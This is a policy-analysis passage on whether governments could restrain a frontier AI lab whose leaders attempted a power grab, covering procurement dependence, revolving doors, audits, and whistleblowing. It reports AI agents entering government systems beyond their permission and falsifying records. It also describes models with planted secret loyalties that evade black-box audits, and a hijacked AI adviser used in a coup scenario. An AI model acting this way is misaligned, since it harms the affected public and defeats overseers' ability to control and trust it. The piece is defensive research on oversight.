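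Trump's main instruction was to keep the United States ahead in AI, and Clayton agrees with it. He told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and he rejects halting development. If a lab's leaders did something suspicious, Clayton would be overseeing the intelligence agencies while also being responsible for the lab's success. Ferguson and Michael are in a similar position. Ferguson is investigating companies whose progress he has now been asked to promote, and Michael's department buys their products.

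Clayton also once led the board of Apollo Global Management, an investment firm that has put billions of dollars into AI and digital infrastructure projects, according to Népszava's *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét*. But he has been a federal prosecutor and SEC chairman too, and probably understands corporate misconduct better than most people who could have had the job. His appointment does not show that he would protect a lab.

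### The Australian hearing

Australia took longer to respond because OpenAI was slow to tell it. The company learned in August that its model had entered the Medicare portal, and reported this on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month and raised it at the United Nations. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

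A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear. Kwon apologized and said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first and had treated the breach as a technical matter for technical staff. He said the company would now tell victims at once, and that the previous week it had reported another hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare breach "utterly unacceptable".

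The Australian government has set up a task force to investigate the breaches. It is also examining whether the Medicare breach broke Australian law and considering a rule that would require companies to report such incidents. OpenAI says it would welcome the rule. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) describes the governing Labor party as keen to attract investment from American AI companies, which may make it cautious about penalties. Australia has still considered more new law than the White House has, although it has less power over a company based in California.

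### Donations and promoted investments

The labs and their executives have political weight in Washington. In January 2025 Trump stood beside Altman at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Campaign finance filings show that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, also helped to fund Leading the Future, a group of committees that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict state regulation of AI. Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024.

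In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

These sums fit the pattern of 2026, when the administration punished Anthropic and signed agreements with OpenAI. But this doesn't show that money was the cause, because Anthropic had also refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI had accepted them. Brockman's donation did not spare OpenAI a subpoena. Donations more likely helped executives get a hearing at the White House, which resulted in a voluntary accord, but Trump had also opposed regulating AI for other reasons.

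### Accident or dependence?

The American response was mild because the companies disclosed the intrusions themselves, said they were accidents and promised to improve. OpenAI also delayed its newest model over safety concerns. Officials had little reason to think the intrusions were deliberate, and they would probably have treated a firm outside the AI industry in much the same way. The main federal hacking law punishes intentional access, so prosecutors would struggle to charge a company whose agents broke in without being told to.

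Suppose an agency that counts a twentieth of the harm (w = 0.05, H = 1,000) thought there was a 1% chance that an intrusion was part of a power grab. The left side of the rule from the first section would be 0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.5. That is far less than the 10 the agency would lose by excluding the lab, but more than it would lose by demanding documents if that loss were, say, 0.1. Governments did ask for documents and keep their contracts, as a sensible agency with weak suspicions would do whether or not it depended on the lab.

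When Trump and Clayton argued for restraint, they cited competition with China. Officials did not say they were holding back because an agency could not manage without OpenAI. The concern about China could reflect a different kind of dependence, in which the country relies on its AI industry as a whole. A second supplier would not reduce this dependence, because strict rules or a long pause might slow every American lab at once. This dependence would protect a single lab less well, since the government could remove that lab's leaders and still have the other labs.

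The intrusions are better evidence about the first two of the five steps, noticing and judging. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not emailed. By October the company had told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of data for more. Few governments could repeat that search, and none could start it without the company's records. The authorities were relying on a lab's own models to find out what the lab's models had done, as Cotra fears.

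An honest company will report an intrusion by its agents, though OpenAI took weeks to do so. A chief executive planning a power grab would not report one, and if someone else discovered it, he could call it an accident too. After the summer of 2026, that excuse would sound plausible. Investigators would have to search the company's own records for signs that a person gave the order. Some of those records might be wrong, since OpenAI's agents had already falsified a few without being told to.

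## Shared personnel, contractor influence and enforcement

In 2026 the Pentagon treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, but the two companies differ in so many ways that nobody can be sure which difference mattered. Economists and accounting researchers reduce this problem by comparing hundreds of companies or officials. They have studied whether governments go easier on their largest suppliers, on companies with political ties and on companies that might later hire the official in charge. These studies covered ordinary offences, such as defrauding the army or publishing false accounts, which are far less serious than a power grab.

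### Leniency towards large defence contractors

Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999), in *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence*, studied what happened to companies after the press reported investigations, indictments or suspensions for military procurement fraud. They measured the damage by each company's abnormal return, the part of its share-price change that the market does not explain. If a share normally moves with the market and falls by 2% on a day when the market rises by 1%, its abnormal return is −3%.

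Share prices of contractors accused of fraud fell on average, so investors expected the accusations to hurt them. Contractors outside the hundred largest later lost government revenue, and their losses depended on how much of their income came from government contracts. The hundred largest lost almost no share value or government revenue. Their shares still did better than other contractors' shares after the researchers allowed for company size, the type of fraud and earlier offences.

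Karpoff and colleagues call the large contractors "influential", but the Pentagon may also have had nobody else to buy from. Companies often reach the top hundred by making things that few others can make, so a high rank may reflect friends in government, being hard to replace, or both. The study therefore cannot separate a low w from a high C in the earlier rule. It is also old, and mergers since then have left fewer large defence companies, which has probably narrowed the Pentagon's choice.

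The smaller contractors suffered losses because they relied on the government as a customer, and most frontier labs rely on it much less. For example, nearly all of the billions that Anthropic feared losing in 2026 would have come from other customers.

An agency's main sanction against a dishonest supplier is to bar it from new contracts, either for a fixed term (debarment) or while an investigation continues (suspension). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that campaigns for tougher enforcement, reported in *Fraud Convictions and Settlements Won't Staunch Flow of Pentagon Contract Dollars* that the Pentagon did not suspend or debar the vast majority of contractors with fraud convictions or settlements. A later Pentagon report covering 2013 to 2017 named only nine barred firms, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Defense Contracting Fraud* (2019).

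These counts are weaker evidence than Karpoff and colleagues' comparison. Federal rules treat exclusion as protection against future dishonesty, not as punishment, so officials may properly keep a supplier that has replaced the managers responsible. The later report also did not name the criminal and civil defendants, so it is hard to tell whether large firms escaped exclusion more often than small ones. But excluding the biggest companies would plainly be costly, since POGO's *Federal Contractor Misconduct* (2002) examined 43 contractors that together received more than 45% of federal contract money in fiscal 1999.

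Selling to the government can also improve a company's behaviour. *Government Contracting and Wage Compliance* reports that American firms withheld less of the pay they owed workers after winning government contracts, partly because they improved their internal controls. The improvement was larger where the government had more scope to monitor its suppliers. This supports the view that a state can use its position as a customer to control a company, although firms that win contracts may have been improving anyway. Enforcing wage law also puts little burden on the agency that buys the product, since the supplier keeps delivering.

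### Political ties

*Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that the SEC, which polices company accounts, took enforcement action less often against companies that had long-standing ties to politicians through their own or their executives' donations and lobbying. When it did act, it imposed lower penalties on them. Donations to politicians well placed to put pressure on the SEC had the most effect. Several AI labs and their executives now spend money on donations and lobbying.

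Connected companies might break the rules less. *Political Connections of the Boards of Directors and Defense Contractors' Excessive Profits* (Wang, 2013) describes an earlier version of Correia's study as comparing firms with irregular accounts, which partly answers this objection. But some irregularities are honest mistakes, and a company that can afford lobbyists can also afford lawyers who make its offences harder to prove.

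*Negation of Sanctions* reports a similar pattern for executives who committed fraud. Political contributions were associated with lighter personal penalties, including 89 fewer days in prison. Top executives benefited more than lower-ranked ones, especially where the company's board was weak. These cases are closer to a power grab, in which prosecutors would be charging a lab's leaders.

SEC staff regularly review companies' filings and write to them with comments and questions. In *Is the SEC captured?*, Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017) found that politically connected companies received more of these reviews, and that their reviews covered more issues and involved more senior staff. This seems to contradict Correia, and Heese and colleagues consider it inconsistent with an SEC that serves the companies it regulates.

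Both results could be true if officials risk little by sending a well-connected company a letter but more by prosecuting it, which might bring a call from a senator. American officials responded to the AI intrusions of 2026 in much the same way, demanding documents from OpenAI while keeping its contracts. This would explain why connections protect a company from prosecution but not from letters, though not why connected companies received more letters than others. Perhaps they are more prominent, or perhaps staff check them more carefully because they expect outsiders to suspect favouritism.

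A government may also have its own reasons to spare a company. Heese argues in *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2015) that politicians may influence the SEC on behalf of voters, whatever connections the company has. An administration could protect a frontier lab because voters like its products or think it keeps the country ahead of China, even if the lab did no lobbying.

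The evidence on government money points more clearly to favouritism. In *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts*, Faccio, Masulis and McConnell (2006) compared 450 politically connected firms in 35 countries with similar unconnected firms between 1997 and 2002. Governments were significantly more likely to bail out the connected firms, especially in countries receiving help from the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank. Among bailed-out firms, the connected ones performed worse at the time of the bailout and afterwards, so governments were evidently not choosing the firms with the best prospects. They may still have been saving firms whose collapse would have hurt the wider economy, which a firm's own results would not show.

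Wang describes Khwaja and Mian's study of Pakistani banks, which deals with this problem better. Connected firms borrowed 45% more than others and had default rates 50% higher, but only at government banks. If connected firms had looked like better customers, private banks should have favoured them too.

Political ties may also help make agencies dependent on a lab. In *The Lions Share*, Agca and Igan examined an unexpected rise in American defence spending and found that companies that lobbied received about a third more in defence contracts than companies that did not. They warn that their data cannot show that lobbying caused the difference. If it did, a lab that lobbies well could gradually become harder to replace, and its political ties would then raise C as well as lower w.

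### Proving skill or currying favour

An official who hopes for a private job can impress employers by winning hard cases, which proves his skill and makes him tougher on companies while he is in government. Researchers call this the human capital hypothesis. Under the rent-seeking hypothesis, he instead wins goodwill by treating possible employers gently. The better strategy depends on whether employers want somebody who understands the regulations, as a record of tough enforcement would show, or a friend inside the agency.

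deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested both hypotheses on SEC trial lawyers. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later left for private law firms. The researchers judged toughness by the damages the SEC collected, by whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and by whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

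In cases with damages, SEC lawyers who later joined law firms collected more than their colleagues, but the two groups were about the same on the other measures. The difference was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Moving from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile in the number of such cases a firm handled was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. If these lawyers had been currying favour, they should have been softer, because these firms had the most to gain from lenient enforcement.

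On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when the future specialists worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or when they later joined firms with many former SEC lawyers. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were as tough as the rest. Michael Smallberg of POGO accepted the findings but doubted that a single study could track every way the revolving door might affect the SEC, according to The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*.

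Tabakovic and Wollmann (*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, 2018) found evidence that American patent examiners curry favour with prospective employers. They linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and identified those who later joined law firms that file applications. These examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firm that later hired them, or about 8 to 12 more for every hundred applications.

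This simple comparison could mislead, because some examiners are generous to everybody and some firms submit better applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann controlled for both by comparing each examiner's decisions on his future employer with his decisions on other firms, and each firm's success with that examiner to its success with others. The effect fell only to the lower end of the range. Examiners also could not pick out a firm's easy applications, since the patent office assigns applications more or less at random.

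The same examiners also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in their future employer's postal area, where they might equally have found work. The favouritism towards future employers was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. The decisions were also poorer, because patents granted to an examiner's future employer later received 21% to 27% fewer citations. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not claim that anyone struck a deal, and they point out that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same figures.

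Differences between the two jobs could explain why the studies disagree. An SEC trial lawyer works in public and can show his ability by winning big cases. A patent examiner doesn't become known for rejecting an application, and the supervisor who must approve the decision is usually too busy to review it closely. The law firm also knows the examiner by name from the letters it receives. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also concludes that the effect varies by agency.

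Both findings could even be true of the same person. The SEC study mainly measured how tough lawyers were on average, so it might miss a lawyer who was hard on most companies but lenient with one.

Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, think the risk lies more with the heads of the SEC's divisions than with its staff lawyers. Staff lawyers work in teams and several levels of superiors review their work, so one lawyer has little chance to do a favour. Division heads set the agency's priorities, a process Cox and Thomas consider much more open to industry influence. A decision to confront a frontier lab would also fall to a few senior people, so the studies of examiners and trial lawyers may cover the wrong officials.

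### Former officials at the labs

Wang tested whether directors with political connections help defence contractors overcharge. He studied 96 listed companies among the 500 largest recipients of American defence contracts in 2008 and judged their connections by their directors' earlier jobs. For each year from 2007 to 2009, he compared each company's return on assets (its profit as a share of what it owns) with a similar company's outside the group. The contractors were more profitable than the companies they were matched with, but the gap was smaller for contractors with connected boards.

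Wang suggests that such directors know where the legal limits are and keep the company within them. That is plausible, but the sample is small, and connected boards may be more common in lower-margin work. Profit is also a poor measure of how an agency treats a supplier.

AI companies have recruited former officials too. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the NSA until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June, along with its safety and security committee. A director with his experience could understand a warning from the company's security staff and question the chief executive with authority. He could also act on a warning through the board, which can dismiss the chief executive and briefly did so in November 2023.

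*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* also summarizes critics' worry that former officials will use inside knowledge to benefit their new employers. A former head of an intelligence service knows what its investigators look for, and his former subordinates may accept his assurances without checking them. Nobody has suggested that Nakasone has done this.

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve to advise it part-time. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and senior executives from Meta and the software company Palantir. The fourth, Bob McGrew, had previously led research at OpenAI. The lawyers and examiners in the revolving-door studies left government before they joined a private firm, whereas most of these officers already work for a supplier while they serve. They would probably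 have no say in whether to investigate a lab, but they could influence which products the Army comes to rely on.

On 27 August 2025, Anthropic announced an 11-member council, including a former senator and a former intelligence chief, to guide its work for American defence and other government agencies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interpreted the council as a way to secure the company's place in the national security market. Six months after the announcement, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

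The council evidently did not protect Anthropic. Former security officials had contacts and experience, but agencies take orders from the people currently in office. The dispute might have come sooner or ended worse without such links, so the case does not prove that they are useless.

These prominent appointments reveal little about lower-level staff. An engineer who moves between a lab and the government office that tests its models might matter more than any director, but the move would not make the news.

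### From fraud and patents to a power grab

Most of the evidence about toughness comes from cases that enforcers chose to bring. deHaan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see which companies the SEC had investigated but not charged. Britain's inquiry into BAE's Saudi deals would be missing from such data, because the Serious Fraud Office stopped it before charging anybody. A favour to a lab's leaders would probably also mean that no charges were brought. Toughness after charges is therefore weak reassurance, and Correia's finding that connected companies face fewer enforcement actions is more relevant.

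An examiner who approves a weak patent risks little personally, but an official who ignored a coup would have to live under its leaders if it succeeded and might go to prison if it failed. The studies may therefore overstate how lenient officials would be towards an open attempt to seize power.

The prospect of a job could also affect officials differently if a lab tried to seize power. SEC lawyers and patent examiners can choose among many law firms, all of which value a reputation for skill. An official who is tough on one AI lab could likewise expect offers from its rivals. But if one lab took control of the state, it would be the only employer worth pleasing. An ambitious official would curry favour with the lab if he expected the plot to succeed, and would want credit for exposing it if he expected it to fail. Singh describes soldiers in a coup as acting on a similar guess about who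 will win.

The studies apply best to small decisions that officials make long before anyone suspects a plot, such as whether to report an odd test result or accept the lab's explanation for it. These decisions resemble a patent examiner's because one person makes them, few people check them, and the company may know who that person is. Even a modest bias in each official could matter a great deal if a warning has to pass through several of them.

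Suppose a warning must go through three officials in turn, and each would normally pass it on 80% of the time. Its chance of reaching the top is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Now suppose the hope of a job at the lab makes each official 15% less likely to pass it on, about the size of the effect on patent grants. Each then passes it on 68% of the time, and its chance of reaching the top falls to 31%. If each of the three could go to the top directly, and they decided independently, the same reduction would lower the chance that at least one does so only from 99% to 97%. The CIA's 1985 warning about BCCI, which never reached the Federal Reserve, had no such alternative route.

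## Ways to keep agencies free to act

Governments can use several safeguards against a power grab. They can let warnings travel by more than one route, buy from several suppliers, plan how to leave each one, and rely on overseers that buy nothing from the labs. Each safeguard protects only some of the five steps: noticing a threat, judging it, deciding to act, being able to act and being obeyed.

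### More than one supplier

Forethought recommends that governments develop military AI with systems from several independent labs. An agency could then drop one lab and keep working. If no single lab's models ran most of the armed forces, one set of secretly loyal models could not command them all. But Davidson argues that a disloyal tenth of the forces might win if the rest did nothing, so using several labs does not by itself ensure that the forces obey.

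The Pentagon adopted a similar policy after it excluded Anthropic. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements to put AI from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle on its classified networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that Emil Michael called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He worried that a sole supplier might fall behind its rivals or refuse the department's terms. A second supplier also makes it easier to act against a lab suspected of planning a coup, though he did not have that in mind.

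The eight agreements provide fewer than eight substitutes for Claude, because Microsoft and Amazon joined mainly to supply infrastructure. How well the others have replaced Claude is also disputed. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael's September estimate that about 90% of the classified work had moved. Michael also said that users of the Maven targeting system preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. Six weeks later, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement. Michael was defending his own policy, but some of the reports Toh and Mullins rely on date from March, when the move had barely begun.

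The Pentagon has also made it quicker to add a supplier. Approval for classified networks used to take 18 months or more and now takes less than three, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. This helps an agency that must replace a lab quickly, but it leaves less time to look for problems in the new models.

Buying from several suppliers would protect an agency less if they all depended on the same lab. Forethought warns that separate defence contractors could build their systems with one lab's AI, so a secret loyalty in that AI could spread to all of them. A purchasing office that counts only its direct contractors would miss this shared dependence. Pentagon users, for example, reached Claude through Palantir's Maven.

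If one lab's leaders tried to seize power, the other labs would probably want to stop them, since they would lose their independence too. Inland and Kaiser similarly helped Kennedy in 1962 by refusing to follow US Steel's price increase. Rivalry between labs gives less protection if the president is the one seizing power and every lab wants his business. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that officials insisted on "all lawful use" from all four labs they were dealing with. One official admitted that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three. Reflection, one of the new suppliers, is backed by 1789 Capital, an investment firm where the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. There is no evidence that this won Reflection its agreement, but having such a backer might make it harder for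 a supplier to refuse the president.

Forethought hoped that contract terms would restrain governments, because a government cannot change a lab's terms of service on its own. In 2026 the Pentagon avoided Anthropic's terms by buying from companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

An agency with several AI suppliers may still depend on one if that supplier is far ahead. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the armed forces have several AI advisers, but most staff use the best one. A few officers hack it and make it tell everyone that a coup has already succeeded. To avoid this, an agency would have to give the second-best supplier real work. The Space Force tried this with ULA's rockets and still ended up relying on SpaceX. An agency can at least easily test a weaker AI model against the stronger one every day. But if the leader's advantage were as large as Cotra fears, no purchasing policy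 could create a substitute. Forethought proposes sharing the leading lab's capabilities with auditors, the executive and legislative branches, and more of the lab's own staff, so that its chief executive never has sole use of them.

### Planning to leave a supplier

An agency can also reduce its dependence by preparing to leave. The White House budget office, OMB, set out rules for this in OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). Agencies must include contract terms that keep the cost of switching down. These can require the supplier to:

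- pass on the knowledge needed to run the system;
- provide data and models in a form that another company can use;
- give the agency rights to code and models produced under the contract;
- disclose its licensing terms and prices.

Agencies must also be able to test the system regularly on data that the supplier cannot see. OMB encourages them to require suppliers to restore the previous version if an update falls short, which would help an agency that distrusted a new release. Once an agency decides not to renew a contract, it should agree with the supplier on how to transfer its data.

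These rules are sensible, but they don't apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI that forms part of a national security system, so the agencies most likely to face a power grab are free to ignore them. The Pentagon could adopt the same terms voluntarily. It already gives its buyers standard clauses to enforce Trump's order that the government's language models be truthful and ideologically neutral, using templates it issued in October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

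The General Services Administration has proposed its own clause. Its March 2026 draft included strict rules on moving data between suppliers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). After industry objections, the agency published a narrower version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that under this version contractors need not disclose source code or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies have good commercial reasons to protect them, but an agency without the weights cannot run the model itself or look inside it for a hidden loyalty.

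Lawyers disagree about how much to expect from contracts. Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) calls American reliance on them "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". Contracts bind only the companies that sign them, and the officials who write them can change their minds. They are still the obvious tool for exit planning, because an agency can arrange its own affairs without a new law.

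The best protection against a supplier suddenly withdrawing its model is to keep a copy on government computers, as the Pentagon does with Claude Gov. The Pentagon's agreements also cover open models, whose weights anyone can download, so no supplier can take them back. But a stored copy grows out of date, and keeping one offers no protection if the model's maker built a secret loyalty into it before delivery.

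Agencies could also rehearse replacing a supplier. OMB's memorandum does not tell them to do this or set a maximum time for a replacement. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires something similar of banks, which must write and test plans for leaving the technology suppliers behind their critical functions. A defence department could hold a week-long exercise without one lab's models, record what stopped working, and set a limit of, say, 30 days for restoring it with another supplier.

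Rehearsing the replacement of a lab might let an agency act on much weaker suspicion. Suppose, under the earlier rule, that the agency loses one unit for every month it spends replacing the lab and counts only a twentieth of a harm of 1,000 units. If replacement takes six months, the agency acts once it thinks a plot is 12% likely. If rehearsal cuts the time to half a month, it acts at 1%. A rehearsal would also give the agency its own estimate of that loss, C. The Defense Department had no such estimate in the Bell case and used AT&T's.

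### Overseers that do not buy from the labs

A second supplier and a good exit plan make it easier for an agency to act against a lab, but the agency must still be willing to. Other bodies could notice a plot or press the agency to respond. Two government bodies specialize in testing frontier models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's science and technology ministry.

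| Overseer | Independence from the president | Independence from the labs | Steps it could help with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal courts | Strong: judges serve for life | Strong: judges must step aside if they own shares in a party | Being able to act |
| Congress | Strong when the other party controls it | Mixed: members accept donations from labs' executives | Noticing, judging |
| Inspectors general | Weak: the president can dismiss them | Fairly strong, though their departments buy from labs | Noticing, judging |
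| State attorneys general | Strong: voters elect most of them | Mixed: labs bring jobs and tax revenue to some states | Deciding, acting |
| CAISI | Weak: its superiors serve at the president's pleasure | Weak: it needs labs' cooperation | Noticing, judging |
| AISI | Strong: it answers to British ministers | Weak: it needs labs' cooperation | Noticing, judging |
| Outside auditors | Fairly strong: they are private bodies | Weak when the lab chooses and pays them | Noticing |

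CAISI's position is awkward. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and made it the labs' main government contact for testing, working through voluntary agreements with them. If its staff found something alarming, they would report it to a secretary whom the president can dismiss.

An American president has less power over AISI, which could warn British ministers even if the US government objected. But AISI also tests models by agreement, so a lab with something to hide could send it a version without the problem, or no model at all. Its parent ministry is a possible customer of the labs, having signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to explore using their models in public services. The institute's expertise also comes partly from the labs, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

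Congress will probably do more oversight from January 2027. In the November elections, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes promises by incoming committee chairs to investigate AI companies, the industry's ties to the White House, and Musk's Starlink. A committee can demand documents from a lab without asking the president. But members may be slow to organize, since some incoming chairs are lobbying against a special AI panel that would take work from their committees. Democrats may also look harder at Musk than at executives who support them.

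Congress can also learn more when it has something to bargain with, as John Kerry did in the BCCI affair when the CIA's next director needed Senate confirmation.

### State audit laws

States can act even when federal officials are reluctant. In July 2026, Illinois passed the first American law requiring outside audits of frontier labs. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that, from 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million penalty is less than 0.6% of the revenue of any company the audit rule covers.

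California's 2025 law and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, have no such requirement. All three laws focus on extreme harms such as help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. None was designed to catch a chief executive planning to take over the state. But the Illinois law might help indirectly, because large developers must publish a safety framework that covers the risks of using their models internally, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Forethought expects a chief executive's plot to begin with internal use.

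The audits check compliance, so an auditor may have little reason to look for a secret loyalty if neither the law nor the company's framework mentions one. The company also picks the auditor. Wirecard's auditor, EY, approved its accounts for years before the missing €1.9 billion came to light. A state could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor itself and billing the company for the audit.

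Attorneys general also need people who understand the technology. New York's attorney general created a unit on 17 November 2026 to enforce the state's AI safety laws and give technical help to other investigations. Smaller states may find such a unit harder to afford.

The federal government may override these state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from one Republican and one Democrat, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let stronger state laws stand. The case for one national standard is reasonable, since companies would otherwise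 face many different sets of rules. But if only federal officials could enforce it, a president who favoured a lab could block all enforcement against that lab.

### Looking for secret loyalties

An outside auditor needs a way to find a secret loyalty, and research so far suggests that questioning the model is not enough. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open models to favour a particular politician in certain situations and behave normally otherwise. Auditors who did not know which politician the models favoured could not reliably tell them from ordinary models, and knowing the name helped a little. Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model could pick out the planted examples even when they were a small share of the data, though less accurately as that share fell.

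Forethought cites a 2025 experiment on hidden objectives with a similar result. Teams with access to the training data found the objective, and a team that could only question the model did not. Researchers planted the loyalties or objectives in these experiments. A lab's leaders could put far more effort into hiding a loyalty and would be hiding it in a much larger model.

Auditors need to see the training data, the code and the records of who changed them, all of which the lab holds. Forethought also proposes taking a digital fingerprint of each model when training ends and storing copies in several places. An agency could compare its own copy of the model with the fingerprint to detect later tampering. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty the model acquired during training, so the lab would also need to split training between teams and have several people review the code.

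If this worked, it would help agencies notice and judge problems, and they could trust their own machines to obey them. But an auditor's findings would still have to reach someone willing to act on them. The Swiss army, for example, tested a Crypto AG machine, got an inconclusive result and did not pursue it.

### Protecting people who report

Employees may notice what auditors miss, as Crypto AG's former head of research did in 1977. The Illinois law gives lab employees confidential ways to report safety concerns and protects them from retaliation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California's law also protects certain employees who report serious risks. These protections would matter most while labs still need many employees, because AI systems that replaced them could be trained not to report concerns.

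Forethought suggests training AI systems to alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup. That could make up for the missing employees, but false alarms, like the homicide tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, are a serious problem. Officials who received many false reports might ignore a real one. A lab's leaders could also train the reporting out of the models they used themselves.

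Staff who work on secret contracts have fewer options for reporting abuses. Federal law protects employees of defence contractors who report abuses to Congress, an inspector general or the Justice Department, but the protection does not cover work for the intelligence agencies. An engineer who gave classified evidence to a state prosecutor could face charges.

Intelligence officers can complain to their inspector general, who passes urgent and credible complaints to the Director of National Intelligence. The director must send them to Congress within seven days. In 2019 an officer complained about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, and the inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible. The acting director withheld it on the Justice Department's advice. Congress learned of it only because the inspector general told the intelligence committees, and received the text about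 two weeks later. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

Congress could close this gap by letting inspectors general send such complaints directly to committee members from both parties. Forethought likewise wants information about frontier labs to reach legislators from all major parties. The three South African intelligence chiefs had no such route in 2011.
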